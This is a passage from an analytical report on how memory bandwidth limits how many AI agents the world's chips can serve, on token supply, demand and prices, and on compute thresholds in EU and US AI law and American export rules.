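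The choice of model changes the number of agents by a factor of 11 to 57, far more than any likely error in the HBM projection. The calculation also assigns all the hardware to agents and none to training, and Li and Bye warn that slow data-centre construction could delay the hardware's use. The amount of memory per chip is also uncertain. If more buyers choose shorter HBM stacks, as some of SK hynix's customers are doing, the same total memory will equip more chips, but each chip will hold fewer agents.

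### The Inference Performance Index

In H100 equivalents, a chip with twice the arithmetic rate counts twice as much. But on Artificial Analysis' agent benchmark, a GB300 ran about 41 times as many agents as an H200, though the GB300's arithmetic rate is only 7.6 times as high. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an alternative, the Inference Performance Index. It compares chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as their arithmetic rate, and expresses the result in GB300 equivalents.

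An index that gives each chip one score must assume a way of using it, and the score depends heavily on that assumption. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives an example from MLPerf Endpoints, a new benchmark. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system generated 48,929 tokens per second, or about 32 per user, and the slowest tenth of users waited more than 9 seconds for an answer to begin. With five requests, each user got 161 tokens per second after a wait of about 0.2 seconds, but the total was only 804. The capacity of the same type of system therefore varies 60-fold with the service its operator wants to sell. Rankings also depend on the model, as the AgentX results for MiniMax M3 showed.

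On 18 November, Li combined the index with chip sales and found that the world's capacity for serving agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold. The world's chips could therefore serve about 77 percent more agent work per unit of arithmetic than a year earlier. Although the usual conversion overstates how many agents the world can run, that number is growing faster than the conversion implies.

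Extrapolating the 4.6 would be risky, because a change in the mix of chips can produce such a jump without the growth continuing. Suppose a new chip serves five times as many agents per operation as an old one. If the new chips' share of the world's arithmetic rose from zero to 19 percent, the average number of agents served per operation would rise by 77 percent. Once every chip is of the new type, agent capacity grows only as fast as arithmetic, unless the next generation brings another jump. NVIDIA's early results for Vera Rubin suggest that it might, at least at some speeds.

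### World supply and demand for tokens

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated world token supply using the serving model described earlier. It assumed that all of NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 chips, which numbered 1.9 million and 1.5 million respectively at the end of 2025, run only Kimi K2.6. They could generate 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000 input tokens per request, 6 billion with 25,000, and 500 million with 128,000. Divided among the world's population, that is between 150,000 and 7 million tokens per person per month.

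These chips made up only about 40 percent of the world's AI arithmetic capacity, so the total could be higher. But several other assumptions inflate the estimate. Operators also use chips for training and research, and not all of these chips are in 72-chip racks. Kimi K2.6 is also no longer close to the best models. It scores 152 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Kimi's developer sells almost at cost, which would make GPT-5.5 nearly four times as expensive to serve. If so, the same chips could generate only about a quarter as many tokens running GPT-5.5.

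Actual use was well below the estimated capacity for short requests. Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens per second, almost certainly including input, and the newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers at about 5 billion. If there are eight input tokens for each output token, that total includes about 560 million output tokens per second, roughly 1/36 of what the chips could generate with short requests.

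The demand estimate of 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second is what the world's software engineers who already use AI daily would consume at rates based on two technology companies. Epoch AI assumes there are 30 million engineers, of whom 47 percent use AI every day. The lower figure is based on Meta, whose 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about a million output tokens each per day. The upper figure is based on Apple, which reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Because the $300 is a spending limit rather than a measure of use, 4 billion is best read as a ceiling on what this group would use at Apple's budget.

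Both figures assume 25 input tokens for each output token, so it is misleading to set them against the supply for 128,000-token requests. Longer requests mean fewer output tokens for the same total. Meta's 60 trillion would then contain only about 180,000 output tokens per employee per day. Apple's $300 would buy about 6.7 million, if input tokens kept the same average price. The table compares supply and demand at equal length. The last column assumes that supply grows 3.4-fold a year and demand tenfold, as Epoch AI does, so that

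years until demand passes supply = ln(supply ÷ demand) ÷ ln(10 ÷ 3.4)

| Input tokens per request | Supply per second | Demand at Meta's level | Demand at Apple's limit | Years until demand passes supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 0.15 billion | 4 billion | 0.4 to 3.4 |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | 0.03 billion | 1.1 billion | already passed, or up to 2.6 |

On these numbers, a shortage is plausible in 2026, but also in 2029. Supply for agents is probably larger than the table implies, because Epoch AI's supply estimate leaves out caching between turns. However, Epoch AI's conversion of Apple's budget assumes that 80 percent of input tokens are cheap cached ones.

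The tenfold growth in demand is also uncertain, because it comes from totals for Google and for all providers, which include input tokens and cover models of every size. SemiAnalysis' recorded coding sessions had about 134 input tokens for every output token, against 8 in Epoch AI's general request. If all traffic shifted from Epoch AI's ratio to SemiAnalysis', total tokens would rise 15-fold without models writing any more text. Most of the extra tokens would be rereadings of stored context. The waits also depend on how fast supply grows. If supply kept growing at the 4.6-fold pace that Li found for agents, the longest wait in the table would rise from 3.4 years to 4.8.

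### How many agents 70 million terabytes per second could serve

A worked example shows how much the usual conversion leaves out. Epoch AI estimates that all AI chips sold since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of about 70 million terabytes per second. The example assumes that all of these chips run agents on Kimi K2.6, each with 100,000 tokens of context and writing 35 tokens per second, the minimum speed Epoch AI sets for a usable service.

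That bandwidth equals about 121,500 racks, each with 72 GB200 chips and 576 terabytes per second of bandwidth. Every agent needs a new token every 28.6 milliseconds. In that time, a rack running at 30 percent of its rated bandwidth can read about 4.9 terabytes. The weights take up 0.5 terabytes of this, and each agent's cache takes up 3.5 gigabytes, at 35 kilobytes for each of 100,000 tokens. A rack can therefore serve about 1,260 agents, and all the racks together can serve about 150 million.

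For the arithmetic, the GB200 performs 625 8-bit operations per byte of bandwidth. The H100 is close to that, at 591 by the rates in SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, so the exact mix of chips matters little here. The total is about 4.4 × 10²² FLOP/s, of which operators might get 65 percent. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion weights per token, so the usual conversion charges each token 64 billion operations. Attention adds, by Erdil's formula,

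4 × 61 layers × 64 heads × 512 numbers × 100,000 tokens = 800 billion operations

This is more than twelve times the arithmetic for the weights. Based on the recorded coding sessions, an agent must also prefill about five new input tokens for each token it writes. At this context length, prefill takes about 314 billion operations per new token.

| What the count includes | Agents served at once |
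|---|---|
| Arithmetic for the weights only (the usual conversion) | 12.7 billion |
| The same, plus attention in decode | 940 million |
| The same, plus prefill of new input | 330 million |
| Bandwidth | 150 million |

The usual conversion gives more than 80 times as many agents as the bandwidth allows. A forecaster who counts 16-bit operations would start at 6.3 billion, half as many, and still be 40 times too high. Most of the difference comes from arithmetic that the usual conversion leaves out. Including attention cuts the count by a factor of 13.5, and including prefill cuts it by a further factor of nearly three. Applying the bandwidth limit then cuts it by only a further factor of about two. A forecaster who counted all the arithmetic could therefore get the right order of magnitude for this model without considering memory.

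The result also depends heavily on the other assumptions:

| Change to the example | Agents served at once |
|---|---|
| None | 150 million |
| 25,000 tokens of context | 610 million |
| 200,000 tokens of context | 77 million |
| 70 tokens per second for each agent | 68 million |
| A fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step | 120 million |
| Full rated bandwidth | 330 million, limited by arithmetic |
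| Speculative decoding, with a third as many steps | 330 million, limited by arithmetic |
| A cache as large per token as Llama 3 70B's | 16 million |
| Only a fifth of the chips available for agents | 31 million |

Arithmetic becomes the limit with either speculative decoding or full rated bandwidth. Memory capacity is close to being the limit too, with room for the caches of about 450 million agents. The limits set by bandwidth, arithmetic and capacity are within a factor of three of each other, so modest software changes can change which one binds. The type of attention matters more. With a cache like Llama 3 70B's, the number of agents falls by a factor of almost ten. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stores about a fortieth as much per token as Kimi K2.6, so reading its cache would use little bandwidth.

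The example also overstates what older hardware can do. Eight H100s can hold Kimi K2.6's weights and only about 40 of these agents. At 30 percent of rated bandwidth, they can read 230 gigabytes between tokens, less than half the weights. Only operators with enough traffic to fill many servers could get around this by spreading the model across them, as DeepSeek does.

Li and Bye's range of roughly 33 million to 167 million top-tier agents looks similar, but this is partly a coincidence. They count chips that manufacturers have yet to make, but their agents run on more demanding models. Still, a forecast of billions of agents requires either models much more efficient than Kimi K2.6 or agents that hold far less in context.

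### Who gets served first in a shortage

If demand does exceed supply, providers have to decide whose requests to run, and the simplest way is by price. Epoch AI expects tokens from large models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller models, leaving the large ones for work such as coding, where customers will pay more. By Li and Bye's estimates, the hardware for one top-tier agent could run 11 to 57 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. A provider short of chips would therefore choose to run the top-tier agent only if customers paid correspondingly more for it.

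Customers who pay by the token are easy to ration this way because their bills rise with use. Most consumers pay a fixed monthly fee, and Epoch AI notes that these fees have hardly changed, although providers have added more expensive tiers such as ChatGPT's $200 plan. An engineer who spent Apple's full $300 every working day would spend more than $6,000 a month. A provider can't serve many such users on a fixed subscription, so it limits their use. Anthropic has cut quotas at peak hours and encouraged customers to work at other times. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the policy researcher Lennart Heim discusses a similar complaint from developers about rate limits and blocked third-party tools.

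Quotas that vary by time of day are useful because a provider has to own enough chips for its busiest hour. They are weak evidence of a worldwide shortage. A company whose chips are fully used at noon and half idle at midnight would set the same quotas even if chips were cheap, because it would rather shift demand than pay for hardware it needs for only a few hours a day.

AI companies also compete with their own customers for chips. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson values OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at the prices outside customers pay. Monthly doubling would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year, so it can't last long. But a company that believes its agents speed up its research has a reason to serve its staff first. If it did so during a shortage, outside customers would face tighter quotas.

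The richest AI providers can buy a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The computing power of newly sold chips is growing only about 2.5-fold a year. Part of the difference may reflect higher prices rather than more chips, but both companies are probably increasing their share. They have room to do so, since Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute isn't used for frontier AI. If frontier companies outbid other users for that compute, a shortage of frontier tokens could ease without any new memory plants, but the shortage would shift to those other users.

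### Falling prices and the cost of a task

Falling AI prices seem to contradict the idea of a shortage. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and uses the lowest cost of reaching each score at the time. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that this cost is falling six times as fast as the price of computing. Most of the decline must therefore come from better models and software rather than cheaper hardware.

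Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, gets very different numbers using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Tracking each model's own price over time, as statistical agencies do for software, gives a fall of about 10 percent a year. This method misses most of the improvement, which comes from new models. Adjusting for quality with benchmark scores gives a fall of about 52 percent a year, or roughly half.

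The cost of a completed task, on the other hand, stopped falling over the period that Zhu could measure. It is the product of two things:

cost per task = price per token × tokens per task

With reasoning models, the number of tokens per task rose faster than token prices fell. If the price per token halves while a task takes three times as many tokens, the buyer pays 50 percent more for it. Longer outputs also require larger caches, so each token takes more memory to produce.

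Roodman's figures already include token use, because they give the cost of reaching a score rather than the price of a token. The two studies most likely disagree because they follow different models. Roodman uses the cheapest model that can reach the score, so a single efficient new model is enough to lower the price. Zhu's index averages over the market, including many models that nobody choosing on price would buy. The studies also cover different periods, and Zhu's main figures are for 2025 and 2026.

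Both results depend on benchmarks, and Zhu shows how much the choice of benchmarks can matter. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data barely altered the ranking of models (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998). But it changed the gaps between models, which moved the quality-adjusted trend by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the trend's size. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski, 2025) had earlier found that the decline also varies by task. A 13-fold annual fall in price on exam questions may be a poor guide to the cost of running a coding agent for an afternoon.

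In a forecast of diffusion, the two trends apply to different users. Roodman's trend is the better guide for someone who wants the same answers as last year, because that person can switch to a small, cheap model. A company that always wants the best available agent might see no saving. A memory shortage is consistent with both trends, since it would raise the price of large models with long contexts while better small models kept lowering the price of older abilities.

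### Slow adoption as the rival limit

All of this assumes that people would use more AI if they could get it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that organisations adopt new technology only as fast as they can change procedures, train staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Their main precedent is electricity. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

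Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled since the survey. But frequent use is compatible with the argument, because a person can ask a chatbot questions every day without their employer changing how the work is done. Rising token totals do not show that adoption is fast either, because Google can process far more tokens by adding AI summaries to its search results, without any other organisation deciding to adopt AI.

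For ordinary chat, Narayanan and Kapoor's view fits the numbers better. At the end of 2025, NVIDIA's newest chips alone could have generated about 36 times as many tokens as the world was using, assuming requests of typical length. Even if only a tenth of those chips had been serving users, supply would not have limited chat use. For coding agents, the evidence favours a supply limit, because heavy users run into quotas and each takes up far more memory than someone asking a chatbot a question.

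OpenAI's researchers give an idea of what demand looks like when adoption is easy, since they have the skills and the motive, and their employer owns the tools. Similar staff elsewhere may use AI less because adoption is slow, but also because most other companies pay full price for tokens and face quotas. The gap in use between the two groups therefore can't measure how much slow adoption matters.

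A better test would be to watch what happens when a provider raises its quotas or opens a large new data centre without changing its models or prices. Organisations take months or years to change how they work, so if use jumped within weeks, customers must have been waiting for tokens. If the new chips stayed idle until the provider cut its prices, supply wasn't the limit at the old price. A large rise in use after the cut would then suggest that price, rather than slow procedures, had been holding customers back.

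The hardware due by the end of 2027 will provide a larger test of whether supply or adoption limits revenue. Li and Bye calculate that if just 20 percent of it served paying customers at today's prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Revenue at the leading developers has been growing fivefold a year, and at that rate it would reach about $1 trillion by then. If supply has been the limit, revenue should rise well above that trend as the new chips come into service. If adoption is the limit, revenue will stay near the trend or below it, and providers will have to cut prices or leave chips idle, even though memory for those chips was scarce.

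## Legal thresholds counted in training compute

The forecasts in the previous section depend on how many copies of a model the world's chips can run. Laws on advanced AI mostly base their thresholds on a different quantity, the total number of operations used to train the model. Such thresholds are in force in the European Union and California, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and the American thresholds are 10²⁶. A developer training on 10,000 H100s at half their peak 16-bit throughput would reach the EU threshold in about 23 days and the American thresholds in about 234.

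### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" have the heaviest duties of any model developers. A developer must treat a model as one of these if training it used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, unless the developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an official timeline, records that the EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. The amendments did not change the compute threshold, which is still 10²⁵ FLOP in the current text of the European Commission's *Article 51*.

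According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the training-compute threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. Because developers plan large runs in advance, this notice is often due before training starts. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers.

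The guidelines also set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. Above it, the Commission normally considers a model "general-purpose" if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Developers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation unless they count as posing systemic risk.

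The Commission can also add a model below the compute threshold to the systemic-risk class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters, the size of the data set, benchmark results and the number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact.

A developer can also argue that a model above the compute threshold is not among the most advanced. It can't rely on its safety measures to make this argument, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

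The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

### The American states and Congress

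California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every developer of such a model must publish a transparency report when it releases the model. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

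Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of any risks from using their models internally.

Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. The changes included dropping independent audits, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million and excluding all models below the compute threshold, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. California therefore has no equivalent of the EU's power to add a model that falls below its compute threshold.

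New York changed its definitions more than California did. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the version that the governor signed in December 2025, which applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and cost over $100 million in compute. That version also covered models made by distillation (training a small model on a larger one's output) if the compute cost more than $5 million.

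New York's amended RAISE Act, signed in March 2026, is much closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment replaced the compute-based test for large developers with a revenue test. Developers have 72 hours to report incidents, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that also focuses on frontier models. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the same $500 million revenue threshold and a 2028 start date for many of the duties. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out the law's yearly independent audit, which neither of the other two states requires.

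President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a federal reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bring back the 10²⁶ figure. The bill prints it as "10✖26", which would be 260 operations, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office has 10²⁶. The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties of this kind. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in House committees.

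Senators were working on a separate draft in September. It would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

| Law | Line | Who has the heaviest duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | developers of any model over the line, or of a model the Commission adds | in force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | developers over the line with revenue above $500 million a year | in force |
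| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | the same | in force from 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | developers over the line with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | proposed |

### Counting the training compute of Kimi K2

The usual estimate of training compute is

training FLOP = 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

Processing a token takes two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion weights per token, and its Chinese developer, Moonshot, reports that it trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens. The total is

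6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion = 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Kimi K2's training compute is less than a third of the EU threshold and about a thirtieth of the American one, even though the model has a trillion weights.

The Commission's guidelines offer a short formula based on total parameters, but only for some dense models, which use every weight for every token. Someone who mistakenly applied it to Kimi K2 would get 9.3 × 10²⁵, nine times the EU threshold. For other models, developers can multiply the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass, which again gives 3.0 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.

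Any training a developer gives a model after the first large run also counts toward the threshold, because the guidelines treat the result as the same model. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on another 15.5 trillion tokens, its total training compute would be about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still under the threshold. Crossing it would take about 37 trillion tokens beyond the original run.

Long training texts would lower that number, because the formula leaves out attention. With texts of 128,000 tokens, attention takes about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as the weights, so about 10 trillion extra tokens would be enough. The guidelines treat attention as negligible for large models, which is reasonable for short texts but not for training on an agent's long sessions.

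The guidelines count the compute used to generate private training data, even for samples that the developer throws away. By the same reasoning, a developer should count a model's failed attempts during reinforcement learning. The developer doesn't have to count safety evaluations, failed experiments or the training of a larger model that it distils.

The training compute count can also leave out recomputation done to save memory. Developers short of memory during training often discard intermediate results and calculate them again when needed. Two developers could therefore report the same total for the same model even if one had far less memory and did more arithmetic.

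Comparing Kimi K2 with Llama 3 70B shows how little the total reveals about memory:

| | Llama 3 70B | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Memory for the weights, at 4 bits | 35 GB | 500 GB |
| Cache for a 100,000-token conversation | 33 GB | 3.5 GB |

Llama took twice as much compute to train, but its weights need a fourteenth of the memory. A regulator who knew only the training compute could not tell which model was harder to run, or which one a company could offer to more people at once.

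### Reasoning, copies and access

A model can often give better answers if it writes a long chain of reasoning first, or makes many attempts and picks the best. This takes more arithmetic each time someone uses the model but doesn't change its training compute. Memory seldom prevents this for one user, since even 100,000 tokens of reasoning would add only 3.5 gigabytes of cache with Kimi K2.

Memory matters much more for how many copies can run. In the previous section's example, each agent held 100,000 tokens of context and wrote 35 tokens per second. A thousand such agents would fit on one rack of 72 GB200 chips. Ten million would need about 7,900 racks, with roughly 100 petabytes of HBM. Kimi K2's training total is 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP whether it runs as a thousand agents or ten million.

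Serving a model soon takes more operations than training it did. Each token that one of these agents writes takes about 2.4 trillion operations, including attention and the prefill of new input. A thousand agents would perform as many operations as the whole training run in about 13 months, and ten million would do so in about an hour.

The training total also doesn't show who can run a model after its developer releases the weights. At 4 bits, Llama 3 70B fits on a single H100 or a well-equipped personal computer, while Kimi K2 needs something like a server with eight H100s. If engineers later store the weights in fewer bits, more people will be able to run the model, but its training total will stay the same.

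People without enough memory to hold a large model can still run it slowly. A user could keep Kimi K2's weights on a disk and read the 16 gigabytes needed for each token. At 10 gigabytes per second, a 1,000-token answer would take about 27 minutes. That is too slow for a business with thousands of customers, but it might be enough for someone who wants help with a single dangerous task.

None of the three laws in the table's first rows imposes a frontier developer's duties on a company just for running many copies of someone else's model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York excludes companies that only use, license or host other developers' models. In California, a company qualifies as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or plans to use, 10²⁶ training operations.

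As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a company that modifies a model as the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Kimi K2, that is 10²⁴ FLOP, or further training on about 5 trillion tokens. A company that runs ten million unmodified copies does not cross this threshold, though other parts of the EU AI Act may apply to the services it offers.

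### Ord and Hooker against compute thresholds

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that developers are getting more of their progress from inference, the computation a model does when it is used, and that this weakens rules based on training compute. A model below the threshold might match one above it if its user pays for enough reasoning. How dangerous the model is would then depend partly on the user's budget, which nobody knows when the model is released.

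Ord separates this from inference that developers use during training, for example to generate better training data. The EU's guidelines already count much of the second kind toward training compute. A developer that has a model write millions of solutions and then trains on the best ones must count the computation used to write them all, but a customer's use of the finished model for the same task adds nothing to the total.

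Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argues more broadly in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will soon pick out the wrong models. One of the paper's examples is Falcon 180B, an open model from 2023 that Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later.

By the usual formula, Falcon took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³. Llama had about 1/22 as many weights but used nearly a fifth as much compute, because Meta trained it on far more text. The example is therefore better evidence against thresholds based on model size than against thresholds based on training compute. Still, a fivefold reduction in about a year is large when the EU and American thresholds are only a factor of ten apart.

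Distillation widens the gap. Suppose a developer spends 10²⁶ FLOP training a large model, then uses it to generate a trillion tokens for training a small one. If the large model uses 100 billion weights per token, the calculations with those weights take about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the EU guidelines, the small model's total includes the compute used to generate the text, but not the 10²⁶ FLOP of training that made the text useful for training. New York's original law had a clause for distilled models, but the definition Davis Wright Tremaine quotes from the amended law includes only the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold.

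Hooker recommends thresholds that adjust as the field changes, such as a percentile of the compute used for recent models, combined with other measures of risk. Existing laws do this only partly. The Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its training-compute thresholds but not lower them. This is odd because the bill would also require them to consider improvements in algorithms. Such improvements let developers reach a dangerous capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the thresholds.

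### The defence of a cheap first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend the thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and argue that regulators should use it only to decide which models to examine further. Compute suits this purpose because it correlates with capability, developers can calculate it before they train a model, and outsiders can check it. Regulators can then test the models above the threshold and base any further requirements on the results.

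Under the EU's procedure, a developer's notification needs only an estimate of training compute to two significant figures, and the European Commission accepts an error of up to 30 percent. Few developers have to follow the procedure, since the Commission estimates that training a model to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold costs tens of millions of euros. Benchmarks would measure capability more directly, but a developer can run them only once it has a model to test.

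This answers most of the objection about copies. A filter applied before release can't count copies that don't exist yet, and Heim and Koessler never meant it to measure deployment. It is a weaker answer to Hooker and Ord, because a filter also has to catch dangerous models. In the EU, the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold. California has no such power, so its law will completely miss any dangerous model below its threshold.

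How much the number of copies matters also depends on the harm a law is meant to prevent. California defines catastrophic risk by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. One copy could be enough to cause such an incident if it helped someone make a biological weapon. The EU's definition of systemic risk includes effects on the EU market that come from a model's "reach", which training compute does not indicate.

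### Counting companies, users or inference

The American laws already add a test of company size based on revenue, which is practical because companies record revenue in their accounts and auditors check it. But a new laboratory can train a frontier model with its investors' money before it has much revenue. In California, such a laboratory would have to publish a transparency report but not a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

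The FRONTIER Act is meant to cover such companies by using a spending threshold. Its middle tier starts at $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, but the company must also have had more than $50 million in revenue over the same period. A laboratory with no revenue would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent, unless officials could attribute an affiliate's revenue to it.

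A threshold based on the number of users would track the number of running copies more closely than training compute does, and the EU already considers users when it decides whether to classify a model as having systemic risk. User counts work reasonably well for chatbots but badly for agents, because one person can run many agents at once. If a model's weights are released, there may be no user count, since the developer can't see who has downloaded copies from other people.

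Inference compute would measure use most directly. A law could set a threshold in FLOP per month for all the copies of a model that a company runs. The difficulty is deciding which operations to count. For the Kimi K2 agents above, counting all operations gives a total 38 times as high as counting only those that use the weights.

Regulators could avoid that question by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed and hours of use, but this would count unused capacity as work. Going by Yuan and Long's utilisation figures for DeepSeek-R1, an operator with a large cluster could do more than 30 times as much work per chip as one with a single server.

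Cloud companies could help check such reports because they know who rents their chips and for how long. But they generally don't know which model a customer is running, and finding out could mean inspecting confidential work. An operator could also stay under a monthly threshold by dividing its traffic between several companies, unless the law added their totals together. Nobody could know before release whether a model would cross this threshold, so it could supplement a training threshold but not replace it.

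### A threshold on installed memory

A memory threshold would apply to the hardware a company has installed, whether or not it is in use. Export rules already cover the memory of individual chips, but a deployment law would have to apply to the total across whole data centres. The simplest unit would be gigabytes of HBM. Manufacturers fix the amount when they package a chip, so an inspector who knew how many chips of each type a company had could work out the total.

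A threshold based on memory would be easier to verify than most alternatives. Three companies supply almost all of the world's memory, so regulators could check what data centres declare against sales records from those companies and from chip designers. The records would be less useful for smuggled chips or for Chinese chips that use domestic memory. They also identify a chip's buyer, which may not be the company using it, so a law would have to require reports from the owner, the customer renting the chip, or both.

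The larger problem is that a gigabyte doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of AI. Take a line of one petabyte, which about 3,500 GB300 chips would reach. The table shows how many caches of 100,000 tokens would fit in that much memory, ignoring the weights:

| Model | Cache for each conversation | Conversations that fit in one petabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 33 GB | 30,000 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.5 GB | 285,000 |
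| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.09 GB | 11 million |

The range is about 370-fold. The chips couldn't serve all 11 million conversations at a useful speed, because bandwidth or arithmetic would run out first. But a threshold that seemed strict for Llama 3 70B would be very loose for a model with a compact cache, and regulators would have to revise it whenever designers found a way to shrink the cache.

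Operators could also move data out of the memory that the law counts. If the law counted only HBM, they could keep the caches of waiting agents in ordinary DRAM, as many already do, or switch to chips like Groq's or Cerebras's, which have no HBM. If high-bandwidth flash reaches the market, some operators could store model weights there. Counting every kind of memory would close these gaps, but it would also cover web hosts and banks whose servers have plenty of DRAM and never run a large model.

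Some of this avoidance would be difficult. Offloading to DRAM helps mainly with waiting conversations, so an operator with many active ones would still need a lot of HBM. Bandwidth would be harder to replace than capacity, and for many agents it is also closer to the real limit. A law could therefore count bandwidth in terabytes per second instead, which inspectors could also calculate from the number of chips. Differences between models would still matter, since a compact cache saves as much bandwidth as capacity.

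Even with a perfect count of installed memory, a regulator could not tell whether a company used its chips for training, for serving a harmless model or for serving a dangerous one. Installed memory therefore makes more sense as the basis for a register of large sites than as a trigger for safety duties. With a training-compute threshold and a register, the regulator would know which models to test and which companies could run millions of copies of them, but it would still have to ask those companies what they were running.

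## Export rules that count memory

Memory is one criterion in American export law for which AI chips companies may sell to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, began restricting these chips in October 2022. Its first rules did not cover memory, and NVIDIA responded with a chip for China that had low arithmetic throughput and high memory bandwidth. Since then the US government has included memory bandwidth in three restrictions, one of which lasted only three months.

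### The 2022 and 2023 rules

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip was controlled only if it met two thresholds. Its trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to reach 4,800. It also had to transfer data at 600 gigabytes per second to or from chips "other than volatile memories" (quoted in Covington, 2022). HBM is volatile memory, so the rule deliberately excluded memory bandwidth. For chips that met both thresholds, BIS (2022) adopted a presumption of denial for most licence applications, meaning it would normally refuse them.

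NVIDIA only had to bring its chips below one of the rule's two thresholds. It slowed the links between chips on the A100 and H100 and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800, with the same arithmetic performance and memory. The A800 appeared about a month after the rule. The slower links did limited damage, at least for serving models, since DeepSeek ran its service on H800s.

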